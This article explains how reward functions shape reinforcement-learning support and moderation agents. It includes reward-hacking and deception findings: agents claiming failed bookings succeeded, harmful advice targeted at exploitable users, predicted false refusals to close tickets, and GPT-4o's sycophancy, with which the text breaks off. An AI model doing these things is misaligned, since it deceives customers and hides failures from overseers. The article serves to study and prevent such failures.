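# Designing reward functions for AI agents that resolve support tickets or moderate content

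## How a reward changes what a support or moderation agent does

In reinforcement learning, developers let an AI system attempt a task many times, score each attempt using a rule called the reward function, and adjust the system so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more frequent. Companies use this method to train language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, to work as agents, which can take actions such as looking up an account or issuing a refund as well as write. Customer support and content moderation are two jobs for such agents. In June 2026, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, launched a paid service for this kind of training. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI launches multi-turn reinforcement learning for AI agent model customization* (2026) describes training that rewards the full sequence of decisions an agent makes across a task.

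Training an agent with a reward function makes it better at whatever the function scores. Whether it also gets better at solving customers' problems or judging posts depends on how closely the score matches its performance on those tasks.

### What the two agents do

A support agent starts with a customer's message, written rules and tools, which are functions for reading or changing the company's records. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of such agents. In its retail version, the agent can cancel or modify a pending order, return or exchange a delivered one, change an address or answer a question. The agent has seven tools that change the records and eight that do not. A second language model plays the customer, so the agent has to draw out the details in conversation. The tools block some forbidden actions, but other rules exist only in the written text,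 and the agent can break them.

An agent in live service may be able to look up information but not change it. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that the company T-Tech runs to handle questions about its referral programme, which pays customers for inviting friends. The agent has seven read-only tools. After consulting them, it answers, asks a clarifying question, hands the case to a human operator or exits.

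A moderation agent takes a piece of content and the platform's rules and makes a decision. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest kind, a classifier trained at Meta. Its prompt contains an instruction, the rules, the content, and details such as the account's name, country and follower count. The model reasons through the rules step by step and gives a yes-or-no label with a probability, and a threshold turns the probability into a decision. The classifier has no tools and cannot hand over a case, so Meta's experiments cover only the decision. AWS's *Best practices for multi-turn reinforcement learning in Amazon SageMaker AI* describes a fuller agent, for both support and moderation, that reads instructions, calls tools, reads the results, chooses the next step and recovers from mistakes before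 it commits to an answer.

The first of two invented examples is a refund case. A customer writes that her EUR 60 order arrived damaged 12 days ago and asks for her money back. The shop's rules allow refunds up to EUR 100 within 30 days if there is a photo of the damage. She has a photo but has not attached it. The agent can look up the order, save a photo to it, record a refund, end the conversation or hand it over to a human operator.

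In the scam-report case, a user reports a post that offers concert tickets at half price and asks for a bank transfer in advance. The platform's rules permit private sales but forbid fraudulent offers. The agent can look up the account's age and earlier complaints against it, then leave the post up, remove it or pass it to a human reviewer. The agent makes an error if it removes an honest seller's post (a false removal) or leaves a swindler's post up (a missed violation).

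### Why companies do not simply copy past replies

Most companies already have thousands of replies and decisions made by their staff. The obvious approach is to train the model to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning.

Staff replies are poor models for an agent that sees less than the staff did. Stoianov and colleagues split 2,760 operator replies into 8,680 factual claims and checked each one against the documents and records open to the agent. These sources fully supported 74.8% of the claims, and only 54.8% of the replies had nothing unresolved. The operators may have been right, since they could consult records that the agent could not, but a model that copies them learns to state a payment date without evidence. A model trained on replies rewritten to keep only the supported claims addressed the customer's need in only 55.2% of test cases, against 80.4% for one that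 imitated filtered transcripts of a stronger model.

The fair comparison is between that better imitator and an agent trained by reward. T-Tech started both from the same base model and tested them on 500 held-out conversations. A judge model (a language model that scores another model's output) flagged unsupported or rule-breaking statements in 13.6% of the imitator's text answers and 8.6% of the reward-trained agent's, even though the reward-trained agent answered far more often (88.9% of cases against 60.2%). However, the reward-trained agent met the customer's need less often (71.5% against 80.4%). The same judge model had supplied scores during training, which weakens the comparison somewhat. A live trial gives firmer evidence, with human assessors finding unsupported claims in 5.0% of the imitator's answers and 0.6% of the reward-trained agent's.

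In moderation, the main argument for training with a reward is that it needs fewer costly expert labels. Meta's expert reviewers need a couple of months of training and then produce a few hundred labels a week. On three internal tasks, Liu and colleagues found that models trained with a reward on a few hundred examples often matched or beat models trained to imitate tens of thousands. Meta describes the tasks only in outline, so it is hard to say how well this ratio would hold on another platform.

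### One training step

All these experiments used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems, or a variant of it. GRPO compares several attempts at the same case.

Each training step begins with the model attempting each case several times. A complete attempt, with all its messages and tool calls, is called a rollout. Rollouts of the same case differ because the model and any simulated customer choose their words partly at random. T-Tech ran eight rollouts for each of 256 cases per step, 2,048 in all. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, ran four per case for an airline support agent. AWS advises running rollouts against recorded or simulated systems, because an agent that learns by trial and error on live systems will issue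 real refunds and delete real records.

The reward function then gives each rollout a number, and the method converts that number into an advantage, which expresses how far the rollout lies above or below its group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

Rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the case contributes nothing to that step. T-Tech left out the division, which changes how much weight different cases carry. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the choice as a trade-off between biases.

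The last step updates the model's weights to make the text and tool calls in rollouts with a positive advantage more probable, and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less probable. In the basic version, every word of a rollout gets the same advantage, so the greeting counts as much as the refund. A cap on the change in probability keeps each update small. The written rules and the customer's problem affect this calculation only through the reward, Rᵢ.

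The effect can be large over many steps. Modecrua and colleagues, who used a more elaborate turn-by-turn version of GRPO, describe a customer who flatters the agent while asking it to cancel two reservations and change a third. Before training, the agent took 56 turns and 27 minutes and got neither of the two required actions right. After training, it got both right in 28 turns and under ten minutes. The developers chose this single case, but their larger model's pass rate on 200 test conversations also rose, from 58.0% to 69.5%.

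Much of the gain from training with a reward seems to come from making good behaviour more frequent, and little from wholly new behaviour. *DeepSeekMath* found that training raised the accuracy of the majority answer among many samples but did not change the chance that at least one sample was correct. In practice, according to AWS, the reward has nothing to amplify if the untrained model never completes the task.

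### The refund case under two rewards

Suppose the shop's engineers are choosing between two reward functions, each of which returns 1 or 0. The closure reward is 1 if the conversation ends without a human operator. The refund reward is 1 if the shop's records end up showing one refund of EUR 60 for the order and a photo on file. Both look sensible, and the shop's systems can compute either. The model produces four rollouts, which are invented, as is the case.

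| What the agent does | Closure reward | Advantage | Refund reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the photo, records the EUR 60 refund, ends the conversation | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1.00 |
| Says, falsely, that the refund period is over; the customer gives up | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Sends a link to the returns page and ends the conversation | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Asks for the photo, records the EUR 60 refund, then hands over because the customer also has a complaint about the courier | 0 | −1.73 | 1 | +1.00 |

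For the closure reward the mean is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.75. The squared distances from the mean are 0.0625 three times and 0.5625 once; they average 0.1875, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is about 0.43. A closed conversation therefore has an advantage of 0.25 / 0.43, or about +0.58, and the conversation that ended in a handover has −0.75 / 0.43, about −1.73. For the refund reward the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. (The constant ε is too small to matter.)

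Three of the four rollouts change sign between the two rewards. Under the closure reward, the update raises the probability of the false refusal as much as that of the honest refund, and it pushes hardest against a conversation in which the customer got her money. This reward doesn't favour the refund over the two brush-offs, so whichever of the three the model already produces most often will gain the most probability. An agent trained on thousands of such cases can be expected to avoid handovers and to end conversations in any way that closes the ticket. Under the refund reward, the brush-offs become less probable and asking for the photo becomes more probable, because a refund without a photo earns nothing.

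The refund reward has gaps too. An agent could earn the full reward even if it recorded the refund correctly but never told the customer, or if it handed over every conversation once the refund was recorded.

### Proxies and reward hacking

The shop wants the agent to solve the customer's problem within the rules, which is the end task. Ticket closure and customer satisfaction are proxies, or measurable stand-ins, for that task. AWS's *Multi-turn reinforcement learning* uses satisfaction as the reward in a beginner's analogy about a support ticket, but a customer whose claim the agent rightly refuses may well leave unhappy. When an agent earns reward without accomplishing the end task, as in the false refusal above, researchers call this reward hacking. The term does not imply intent, since the model has only become more likely to do what scored well.

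A proxy can correlate with the true goal before training but not after an agent has been trained to optimise it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a measure that correlates with the true goal under some ordinary, baseline behaviour, and hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that serves the true goal worse than that baseline did. In its example, a traffic system maximises average speed, which usually goes with better traffic among human drivers. The optimised vehicles blocked the on-ramps, so the highway ran freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. A reward for closing tickets could fail in the same way. In a shop's past tickets, closure probably correlates with solved problems because human operators mostly close a ticket once they have solved it, but the agent doesn't have that habit.

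A cleverer proxy does not eliminate the risk. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that, across all possible behaviours, including randomised ones, two reward functions can meet this condition only if one of them is constant, meaning it scores all behaviour equally. A training run reaches only some of the behaviours the theorem covers, so an imperfect proxy may still work well, but engineers have to find out which failures their own agent will reach.

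When Meta rewarded its moderation models for matching the correct label, their explanations quickly shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50, until the models wrote almost nothing before answering true or false. Their performance also soon stopped improving. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking. The name fits if the platform needs the reasons, for instance so that a human reviewer can check why the agent removed a post. If the platform needs only the right decision, the short explanations do no harm in themselves, and the main problem is the limit on performance.

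### Reward, evaluation and business metric

A reward can rise because the agent is doing better work or because it is getting better at hacking the reward, so developers need a second measure. AWS recommends building this independent evaluation before writing the reward. It measures success on held-out cases, which the agent never trained on, and is calculated separately from the reward. In the refund case, a support specialist might read 200 unseen conversations and mark whether each was solved within the rules. The company also tracks a separate business metric in live operation, such as the share of conversations that need no operator. This metric reflects the whole service, including which customers happen to write in that week.

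T-Tech used different measures for its training reward, evaluation and business metric. The reward combined factual support with coverage of the points that operators had made. The evaluation measured errors and whether the agent met customers' needs in 500 held-out conversations, and the business metric was closure. In an eight-day randomised test, closure was 80.8% with the agent, compared with 63.3% with the company's older scripted bot. Stoianov and colleagues did not treat this as proof of resolution, because customers also stop writing when they give up. They therefore counted how many customers came back within 48 hours, which was 28.9% with the agent and 34.1% with the bot. Experts also reviewed 722 segments of the agent's conversations and found a critical error in 0.7% of them.

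## What counts as a resolved ticket or a correct moderation decision

T-Tech reported three figures for its agent in live service: closures, customers who came back, and critical errors. It needed all three because each shows failures that the others don't. A team that writes a reward before defining success will probably score whatever the ticketing system already records, and closure is the easiest of these to find.

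### Five measures of a resolved ticket

| Measure | When the company knows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Closure without a human operator | When the conversation ends | Customers who gave up, or who believed a wrong answer |
| Confirmation by the customer | In the last message, or when a survey comes back | Satisfied customers who say nothing; customers who give thanks for a wrong answer |
| No repeat contact | After a waiting period, usually days | Customers who gave up for good or tried another channel |
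| Correct change to the account | When the conversation ends | Tickets that need only information; whether the agent told the customer the truth |
| Compliance with the written rules | After someone checks the conversation | Whether the problem went away; mistakes in the rules themselves |

Suppose an agent falsely tells the customer with the damaged EUR 60 order that the refund period is over. She replies "OK, thanks" and never writes again. By the first three measures, this ticket is a success. The failure is visible only by checking the shop's records, which show no refund, against the rules, which entitled her to one. The measures can also make a correct decision look like a failure. A customer whose order arrived 40 days ago has no right to a refund, but she may complain and come back twice after an agent correctly refuses her.

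T-Tech's trials show that agents with similar closure rates can differ widely in correctness. Before the eight-day test, Stoianov and colleagues ran a nine-day trial of several candidate agents. The agent trained by imitation closed 82.2% of conversations and the reward-trained agent closed 84.4%. Experts who reviewed samples of those conversations found critical errors in 3.1% of the imitation-trained agent's and 0.9% of the reward-trained agent's. T-Tech aimed to raise closure while keeping critical errors below 5%, which is a sensible way to combine a target with a limit. Both agents met that limit, however, so the company still had to compare their error rates.

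### From 70% closure to 48% resolution

An agent's closure rate can be much higher than its resolution rate. In a hypothetical month, an agent receives 1,000 tickets, closes 700 and hands 300 to human operators. Of the 700 customers whose tickets it closes, 150 return with the same problem and another 70 give up and never return. The closure rate is 70%, but the resolution rate is (700 − 150 − 70) / 1,000, or 48%.

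How much of this gap the company sees depends on how long it waits and what it reads. Suppose 90 of the 150 come back within 48 hours and the other 60 within two weeks.

| What the company checks | Tickets it counts as resolved | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Closure only | 700 | 70% |
| Closure, and returns within 48 hours | 610 | 61% |
| Closure, and returns within 14 days | 550 | 55% |
| The same, plus whether silent customers' problems were solved | 480 | 48% |

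The last 70 customers leave no event in the system, so someone has to look for them. If specialists read a random 200 of the 550 remaining conversations and check the matching orders, they should find about 25 unsolved problems and be able to estimate the total to within about 20 tickets, at 95% confidence. A survey costs less, but customers who have given up on the company may ignore it.

Repeat contact is also limited as a training signal because simulated customers don't contact support again a week later. Developers can use it to label past tickets or check an agent in live service, but not to score a new rollout as soon as it ends.

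The 300 handovers also need a definition. If the shop's rules require a human for 200 of the 1,000 tickets, an agent that follows them can resolve at most 80%. A correct handover therefore has to count as a separate permitted outcome, or the agent will score lower for obeying the rules.

### What sellers of support agents bill as a resolution

Several sellers of support agents now charge for each resolution, so they have had to define what counts as one. HubSpot has charged $0.50 since April 2026 and gives its definition in a help page, *Understand the customer agent*. Intercom's agent, Fin, costs $0.99. Salesforce charges $2, according to Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*. Zendesk bills only for resolutions that a language model has checked. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* describes a similar check for an agent that is still free. These definitions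 were written for billing, and a seller may well train its agent on something else, but a company could copy them into a reward function. They differ most in how they treat customers who stop replying.

| Seller | Does a silent customer count as resolved? | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| Fin | Yes, if the agent's last message was an answer | 24 hours |
| HubSpot | Yes, if the agent shared a source or performed an action | 72 hours |
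| Salesforce, as told to Martin | Yes, after at least two turns of messages | 2 hours in messaging, 10 minutes by voice |
| Zendesk | Only if a language model finds the request satisfactorily resolved | 72 hours |
| Atlassian | Only if a language model judges the conversation resolved | None given |

Fin's billing rules explicitly cover the hardest case, in which a frustrated customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help. This counts as an "assumed resolution", and the company pays for it. The company isn't charged if Fin detects the frustration and hands the customer to a person, or if the customer later returns to the same conversation, even in another billing period. There is also no charge when a customer doesn't reply to a clarifying question. Used as a reward, this rule would favour answering over asking. In the refund case, an agent that got no reply would earn $0.99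 if it had sent a link to the returns page, but nothing if it had asked for the photo.

At Fin's price, the 70 customers who gave up in the invented month would cost the shop $69.30 if each had received an answer. The 150 who returned would cost nothing only if they went back to the same conversation.

According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a conversation can still count as resolved after the customer has asked for a human, if the company has set Fin to collect information first and the customer then stops replying. Intercom also charges for a handover when the company has written a procedure that is meant to end in one, but it lists these handovers separately from resolutions.

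In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's forum, the customer bosbeest (2025) compared Fin's labels with the tickets and reported that Fin had taken part in 40 tickets over four weeks and marked 16 as resolved, but that nine of those 16 were not solved. That leaves seven of 40 tickets solved, or 17.5% (the post gives 12.5%, apparently a slip), compared with a reported rate of 40%. One customer's count of 16 tickets shows that the error happens, but not how common it is.

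HubSpot's rule is easier to satisfy in one respect, because a reply that shares a help article is enough if the visitor doesn't ask for a human or trigger a handover rule within 72 hours of their last message. Later negative feedback does not change the status. Salesforce's rule excludes conversations whose final feedback is explicitly negative. Salesforce's launch announcement promised no charge if a customer "walks away unhappy", but under the rule it gave Martin, the promise covers only customers who say they are unhappy. Salesforce's product head, asked about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, replied that the company cannot see why people leave.

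Zendesk and Atlassian go further by having a language model judge the conversation, which should catch many brush-offs. But Zendesk's check evaluates the text of the conversation, which may not be enough to expose a false statement about the refund period. To catch one, the judge model would also need the order date and the shop's rules.

A reported resolution rate can change even if the agent stays the same. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) gives the old and new formulas for its rate. Until 18 May 2026, the rate counted only "verified" resolutions, which had passed the model's check. It now also counts "contained" resolutions, where the customer stopped replying but the conversation did not pass the check. If 1,000 conversations include 400 verified and 150 contained resolutions, the new formula raises the rate from 40% to 55%. Zendesk told its customers to expect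 an increase, and it still bills only for verified resolutions. Such differences in counting also make it unwise to compare HubSpot's claim that its agent resolves 65% of conversations with the 70% that Salesforce reports for its own help site.

### Four standards for a correct moderation decision

The shop's records show whether a refund was made, but someone has to judge whether the concert-ticket post breaks the platform's rules. A platform can base that judgment on experts' reading of the written rules, the majority view of ordinary reviewers, the outcome of appeals, or the harm users suffer.

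Under the expert standard, a decision is correct if it matches the label that experts in the rules would give. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a way to build such labels. Experts label a small set of examples, and a language model labels the same set from the written rules without seeing the experts' answers. The experts then study the disagreements, ask the model for its reasons and clarify any ambiguous rules. They repeat this until they are satisfied with the rules.

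In the scam-report case, the phrase "fraudulent offers" would fail this exercise because one expert might see a swindler where another sees a seller in a hurry. *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* (Willner and Chakrabarti, 2024) recommends defining every key term, splitting broad prohibitions into narrow categories, and listing what each category excludes before what it includes. In its hate-speech example, a model without a definition of protected groups may overlook gender or treat hobbyists as a protected group. The advice is meant for language models that read rules in a prompt, but people who label training data need the same clarity.

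A usable fraud rule might define a request for advance payment as fraud only if the account making it is less than 30 days old or has an upheld fraud complaint. A low price would not be fraud by itself. The agent can look up both the account's age and its complaint history. This rule will catch some honest newcomers, but the platform can now see that problem and decide whether to accept it.

Expert time is scarce, so a platform may prefer a vote among ordinary reviewers. If three reviewers each judge a post correctly with probability p, and err independently, the majority is correct with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). This is about 90% when p = 0.8, but about 35% for a subtle case where p = 0.4, which is worse than a single reviewer. Voting therefore corrects occasional careless slips, but makes a wrong decision more likely when most reviewers misread the case.

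Appeals, in which users ask the platform to reconsider a decision, look like free evidence of errors. The trouble is that users choose which decisions to appeal. Let e be the share of removals that were wrong, a the chance that an author appeals a wrong removal, and b the chance that an author appeals a right one. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, then

share of appeals reversed = e·a / (e·a + (1 − e)·b)

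If appeals are always decided correctly, the share that succeed equals the agent's error rate only when wrongly removed posts are appealed at the same rate as correctly removed ones. An agent that makes 1,000 removals, 100 of them wrong, has an error rate of 10%. If 40% of the wronged authors appeal and 10% of the others do, the platform receives 130 appeals and grants 40, or 31%. If the wronged authors are mostly newcomers who don't know how to appeal (5% do) and the others include persistent spammers (20% appeal), the platform receives 185 appeals and grants five, or 2.7%.

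Missed violations are even harder to find through appeals, because a scammer won't appeal a decision to leave his post up. The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but small platforms to accept complaints for at least six months, including from people whose reports they rejected, but this helps only if someone reported the post. A decision can also be reversed because of new evidence, such as a seller's proof that she owns the tickets, so the agent may have been right given the information it had. Appeals are a good source of cases to study, but an error rate has to come from a random sample of all decisions, including those to leave posts up.

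Money lost to ticket fraud is a poor measure of whether a moderation decision was correct, even though platforms moderate partly to prevent such harm. The losses become known weeks or months later, and they also depend on the concert season and on what banks do. Sierra's *Outcomemaxxing* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in selling support agents, arguing that charging by outcome works only where the outcome can be "cleanly attributed" to the software. Training needs the same link between a result and a particular decision. Lower losses also don't show that decisions were correct, since removing every private ticket sale would reduce fraud while breaking a rule that permits such sales.

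For an agent whose job is to apply written rules, a correct decision is best defined as the one experts would reach by applying those rules. This definition can cover any post, whether or not anyone complained, and it separates the agent's mistakes from flaws in the rules. But the platform's own experts can be consistently wrong in ways that only outsiders notice, so appeals and harm figures are also worth collecting, mainly to test the rules and the experts.

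### When experts disagree or the rules change

Suppose three of five experts would remove the concert-ticket post and two would leave it up. If the platform records only "remove", an agent that leaves the post up is scored as if it had left up an obvious scam. The experts should first try to resolve their disagreement by rewriting the rule. If they still disagree, the platform can accept both decisions or treat sending the post to a human reviewer as the correct one. It can also drop such posts from training, but it should keep them in the evaluation and report them separately, because the live agent will still encounter them.

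Disagreement between experts also limits how finely a platform can compare agents. If two experts separately label the same 500 posts and agree on 90% of them, an agent that matches one expert on 94% of posts is not clearly better than one that matches the same expert on 92%, because the higher score may only reflect that expert's habits.

Every label also depends on which version of the rules is in force. If the platform bans advance bank transfers for tickets from 1 November, leaving up a post that asks for one is correct in October but a missed violation in November. Training on the old labels would still reward leaving such posts up. The platform therefore has to store the rule version with each label and relabel the affected cases before it trains again. Similarly, if the shop raises its refund limit from EUR 100 to EUR 150, handing over a EUR 120 claim because of its size changes from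 correct to unnecessary.

### A specification to fill in

The table shows a completed one-page specification for the two invented cases. A company would replace the entries with its own and agree on them before anyone writes a formula.

| Field | Refund request | Scam report |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in force | Refund rules, with version and date | Fraud rules, with version and date |
| Permitted outcome and its evidence | Refund: the records show one refund of the right amount and a photo on file, and the agent has told the customer | Remove: the post meets a written definition of fraud, and the agent names the facts that show it |
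| Permitted outcome and its evidence | Refusal: the records or the photo show which condition the claim fails, and the agent has explained it | Leave up: the agent has looked up the account, and no definition of fraud applies |
| Permitted outcome and its evidence | Handover: the claim exceeds EUR 100 or the customer asks for a person, and the operator receives the order details | Refer to a reviewer: the lookup fails, or the rules leave the case open |
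| Meaning of silence | Unresolved, unless the evidence for a permitted outcome is already there | No appeal proves nothing about the decision |
| Time window | Records at the end of the conversation; returns with the same problem for 14 days | Expert labels on a weekly random sample; appeals for six months |
| Forbidden actions | Refunding without a photo; refunding twice; misstating the rules; ending the conversation with a question open | Removing a post for its low price alone; deciding without the account lookup; revealing who reported the post |
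| Who decides disputes | A support lead, who reads both the conversation and the records | Two experts label separately; if they differ, the owner of the rules decides and clarifies the wording |

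## What agents learn when closure, speed or satisfaction is the reward

To apply a specification like this, people have to read conversations and check records, whereas a ticketing system already records closure, handling time and satisfaction scores. Moderation systems likewise log how many posts reviewers clear and what they decide. An agent can score better on each of these metrics without doing its job. Researchers have observed this for satisfaction scores and thumbs-up ratings, but for the other metrics it is a prediction based on how the reward works.

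### Why rewarding one duty harms the others

Economists have studied the same problem in human workers. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. In the model, a bonus for a measured duty makes the worker do more of it, and less of an unmeasured duty if both draw on the same time and attention. One of the paper's examples is the proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

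Take the case of two duties, one that the employer measures exactly and one that it cannot measure at all. The best bonus for each unit of the measured duty is then

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is what one more unit of the measured duty is worth to the employer, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured duty. The ratio C₁₂ / C₂₂ comes from the worker's costs of effort and equals how many units of unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work crowds out. The full formula also adjusts the bonus for noise in the measure and the worker's dislike of risk. Suppose one more closed ticket is worth EUR 4 to a shop, one more careful check of the rules is worth EUR 6, and each extra closure crowds out half a check. The best bonus is then 4 − 6 × 0.5, or EUR 1 per closure. If each extra closure crowds out a whole check, the result is −EUR 2, and the shop would do better to discourage closures.

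Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved a stronger result, using the example of a contractor who remodels a house. They assumed that the job is worthless without some unmeasured quality, such as attention to detail, and that the contractor will do some work for a fixed wage. A bonus for a measurable part of the job, such as finishing on time, then draws all his attention to that part, so the homeowner does best to pay no bonus.

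This argument only partly carries over to a language model, which doesn't get tired or dislike work. But a conversation can't both end at once and wait for a photo, so training that makes one more probable makes the other less probable. The equivalent of a fixed wage is a reward that is the same for every rollout, which leaves the model's habits unchanged. A model that already asks for photos will keep asking until a closure reward trains the habit away.

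Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that when employers can't measure work well, they can also restrict what workers do. The shop could build its refund tool to reject any refund without a photo, so the reward wouldn't need a term for that rule.

### The cheapest way to raise each metric

| Metric used as the reward | Cheapest way to raise it | Observed or predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | Refuse falsely, or send a link and end the conversation; never hand over | Predicted, though a chatbot trained on heart reactions did end conversations early |
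| Handling time | Skip questions and lookups; hand over difficult cases immediately | Predicted |
| Satisfaction score | Tell customers what they want to hear | Observed with simulated customers |
| Thumbs-up or similar reaction | Agree, reassure, hide errors, say a warm goodbye | Observed with simulated and real users |
| Moderation throughput | Decide without looking up the account | Predicted |
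| Agreement with past reviewers | Give the most common past decision; copy past mistakes | Predicted |

Rewarding short handling time encourages handovers, because the quickest way to finish a difficult ticket is to pass it to a human operator in the first message. Rewarding closure discourages them, because a handover counts as a failure. Combining the two metrics to offset each one's flaws can still favour a false refusal over an honest refund. Suppose the reward is 1 for closure minus 0.05 for each minute. In the refund case, an honest refund that takes eight minutes earns 0.60, a false refusal that takes two earns 0.90, and a handover after one minute earns −0.05. Closure alone gives the honest refund and the false refusal equal scores, but the time penalty makes the false refusal score highest. A penalty for each turn of the conversation would have a similar effect.

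Closure is also weak evidence that a reward has worked. T-Tech's randomised test compared complete systems, including the knowledge base and tools, so Stoianov and colleagues can't tell how much of the rise in closure came from training.

In moderation, rewarding throughput discourages an agent from doing the lookup needed to tell whether a reported post is a scam. If 90 of 100 reported ticket posts are honest, an agent that leaves them all up without checking is fast and right 90% of the time, but it misses all ten scams.

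A reward for agreeing with past reviewers barely penalises this agent. If the reviewers left up the 90 honest posts and four of the 10 scams, an agent that leaves everything up agrees with them on 94 posts. An agent that decides every post correctly agrees on 96, so it earns less than one that copies the reviewers' four mistakes and agrees on all 100.

### Agents trained to please simulated users

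*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested satisfaction as a reward by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by current standards, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, another language model played the users and gave the model's answers the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which needs only a good-or-bad label for each conversation. Preliminary tests with another method gave similar results, and the researchers argue that the imperfect feedback caused them.

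One of their four settings is close to customer support. A user asks the agent to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error. The user can't see the error and tends to give negative feedback if the agent mentions it. Within a few rounds of training, the agent learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to talk the user out of booking, for instance by bringing up bad weather at the destination, or to ask for more details as if it had not yet tried to book. The model did almost none of this before training.

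In another setting, users asked a chatbot for advice as they would a therapist. Williams and colleagues made only some users likely to reward harmful advice, and hinted at this in those users' background descriptions. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them and gave harmful advice almost exclusively to them. A support agent that did the same with trusting customers would be hard to catch. If 2% of its 1,000 monthly tickets came from such customers, a random sample of 200 tickets would include about four of those 20.

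The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed in data from standard safety training, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language, which made the model look safer than it was. Second, they had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this, including one with a written set of principles and one that trained the model against the vetoed conversations. These often reduced the harm, but none was clearly best. In the booking setting, vetoes stopped the agent from lying about bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead.

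These experiments show that such behaviour can arise, but not how often it would. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad answers, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. The largest model they tested had 27 billion parameters, and today's much stronger models may behave differently. However, the main condition in the booking setting was that the customer couldn't see whether the tool worked, which is normal in customer support.

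### What later studies found

Showing customers the outcome before they give a rating can remove much of the incentive to mislead them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with a simulated shopping assistant that could see the products' features and a customer who could not. They measured the customer's true benefit separately from the rating. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying EUR 1,000 when EUR 800 would have been enough scored 0.8.

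When the simulated customer rated the conversation immediately, training raised satisfaction while the true benefit fell below zero. In one example, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the assistant falsely claimed that two of the three models had it. When Liang and colleagues instead simulated the purchase and its outcome before asking for the rating, satisfaction and true benefit rose together, and the assistant admitted that none of the televisions was 8K. The simulator has to determine the outcome from the facts, independently of what the assistant said, or the assistant could influence the outcome too.

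For the refund case, this means showing the simulated customer the order record and the refund rules before she gives a score, so that she knows the agent falsely refused her. In live service, the company could send its survey after the refund is due to arrive.

In Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a chatbot's reply would receive a heart reaction, as only about 0.1% of replies do. They added this prediction to a reward that also scored helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions on live traffic, with at least a million prompts each.

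| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3 throughout. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. At the higher weight on hearts, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user was still writing. Han and colleagues saw no such repetition at the lower weight, but both versions asked only about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Most of those questions were probably offers of further help, which a chatbot can drop without much loss. But a support agent that stopped asking questions would not get the photo it needs for a refund.

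The heart predictor also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, and filtering the training data barely helped. It was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so in customer support a false promise of a refund could score as well as an honest one.

A different shortcut appeared in an experiment on telecom support. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) describes training on τ²-bench, where both the agent and the simulated customer can take steps to fix a fault. Much of the early rise in reward came as the agent guided the customer through more of the repairs. Some repairs have to happen on the customer's phone, but simulated customers follow long instructions that real customers might abandon. Changing how training assigned credit to individual steps reduced this reliance on the customer.

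### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, favouring answers that would please users over honest or sensible ones. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

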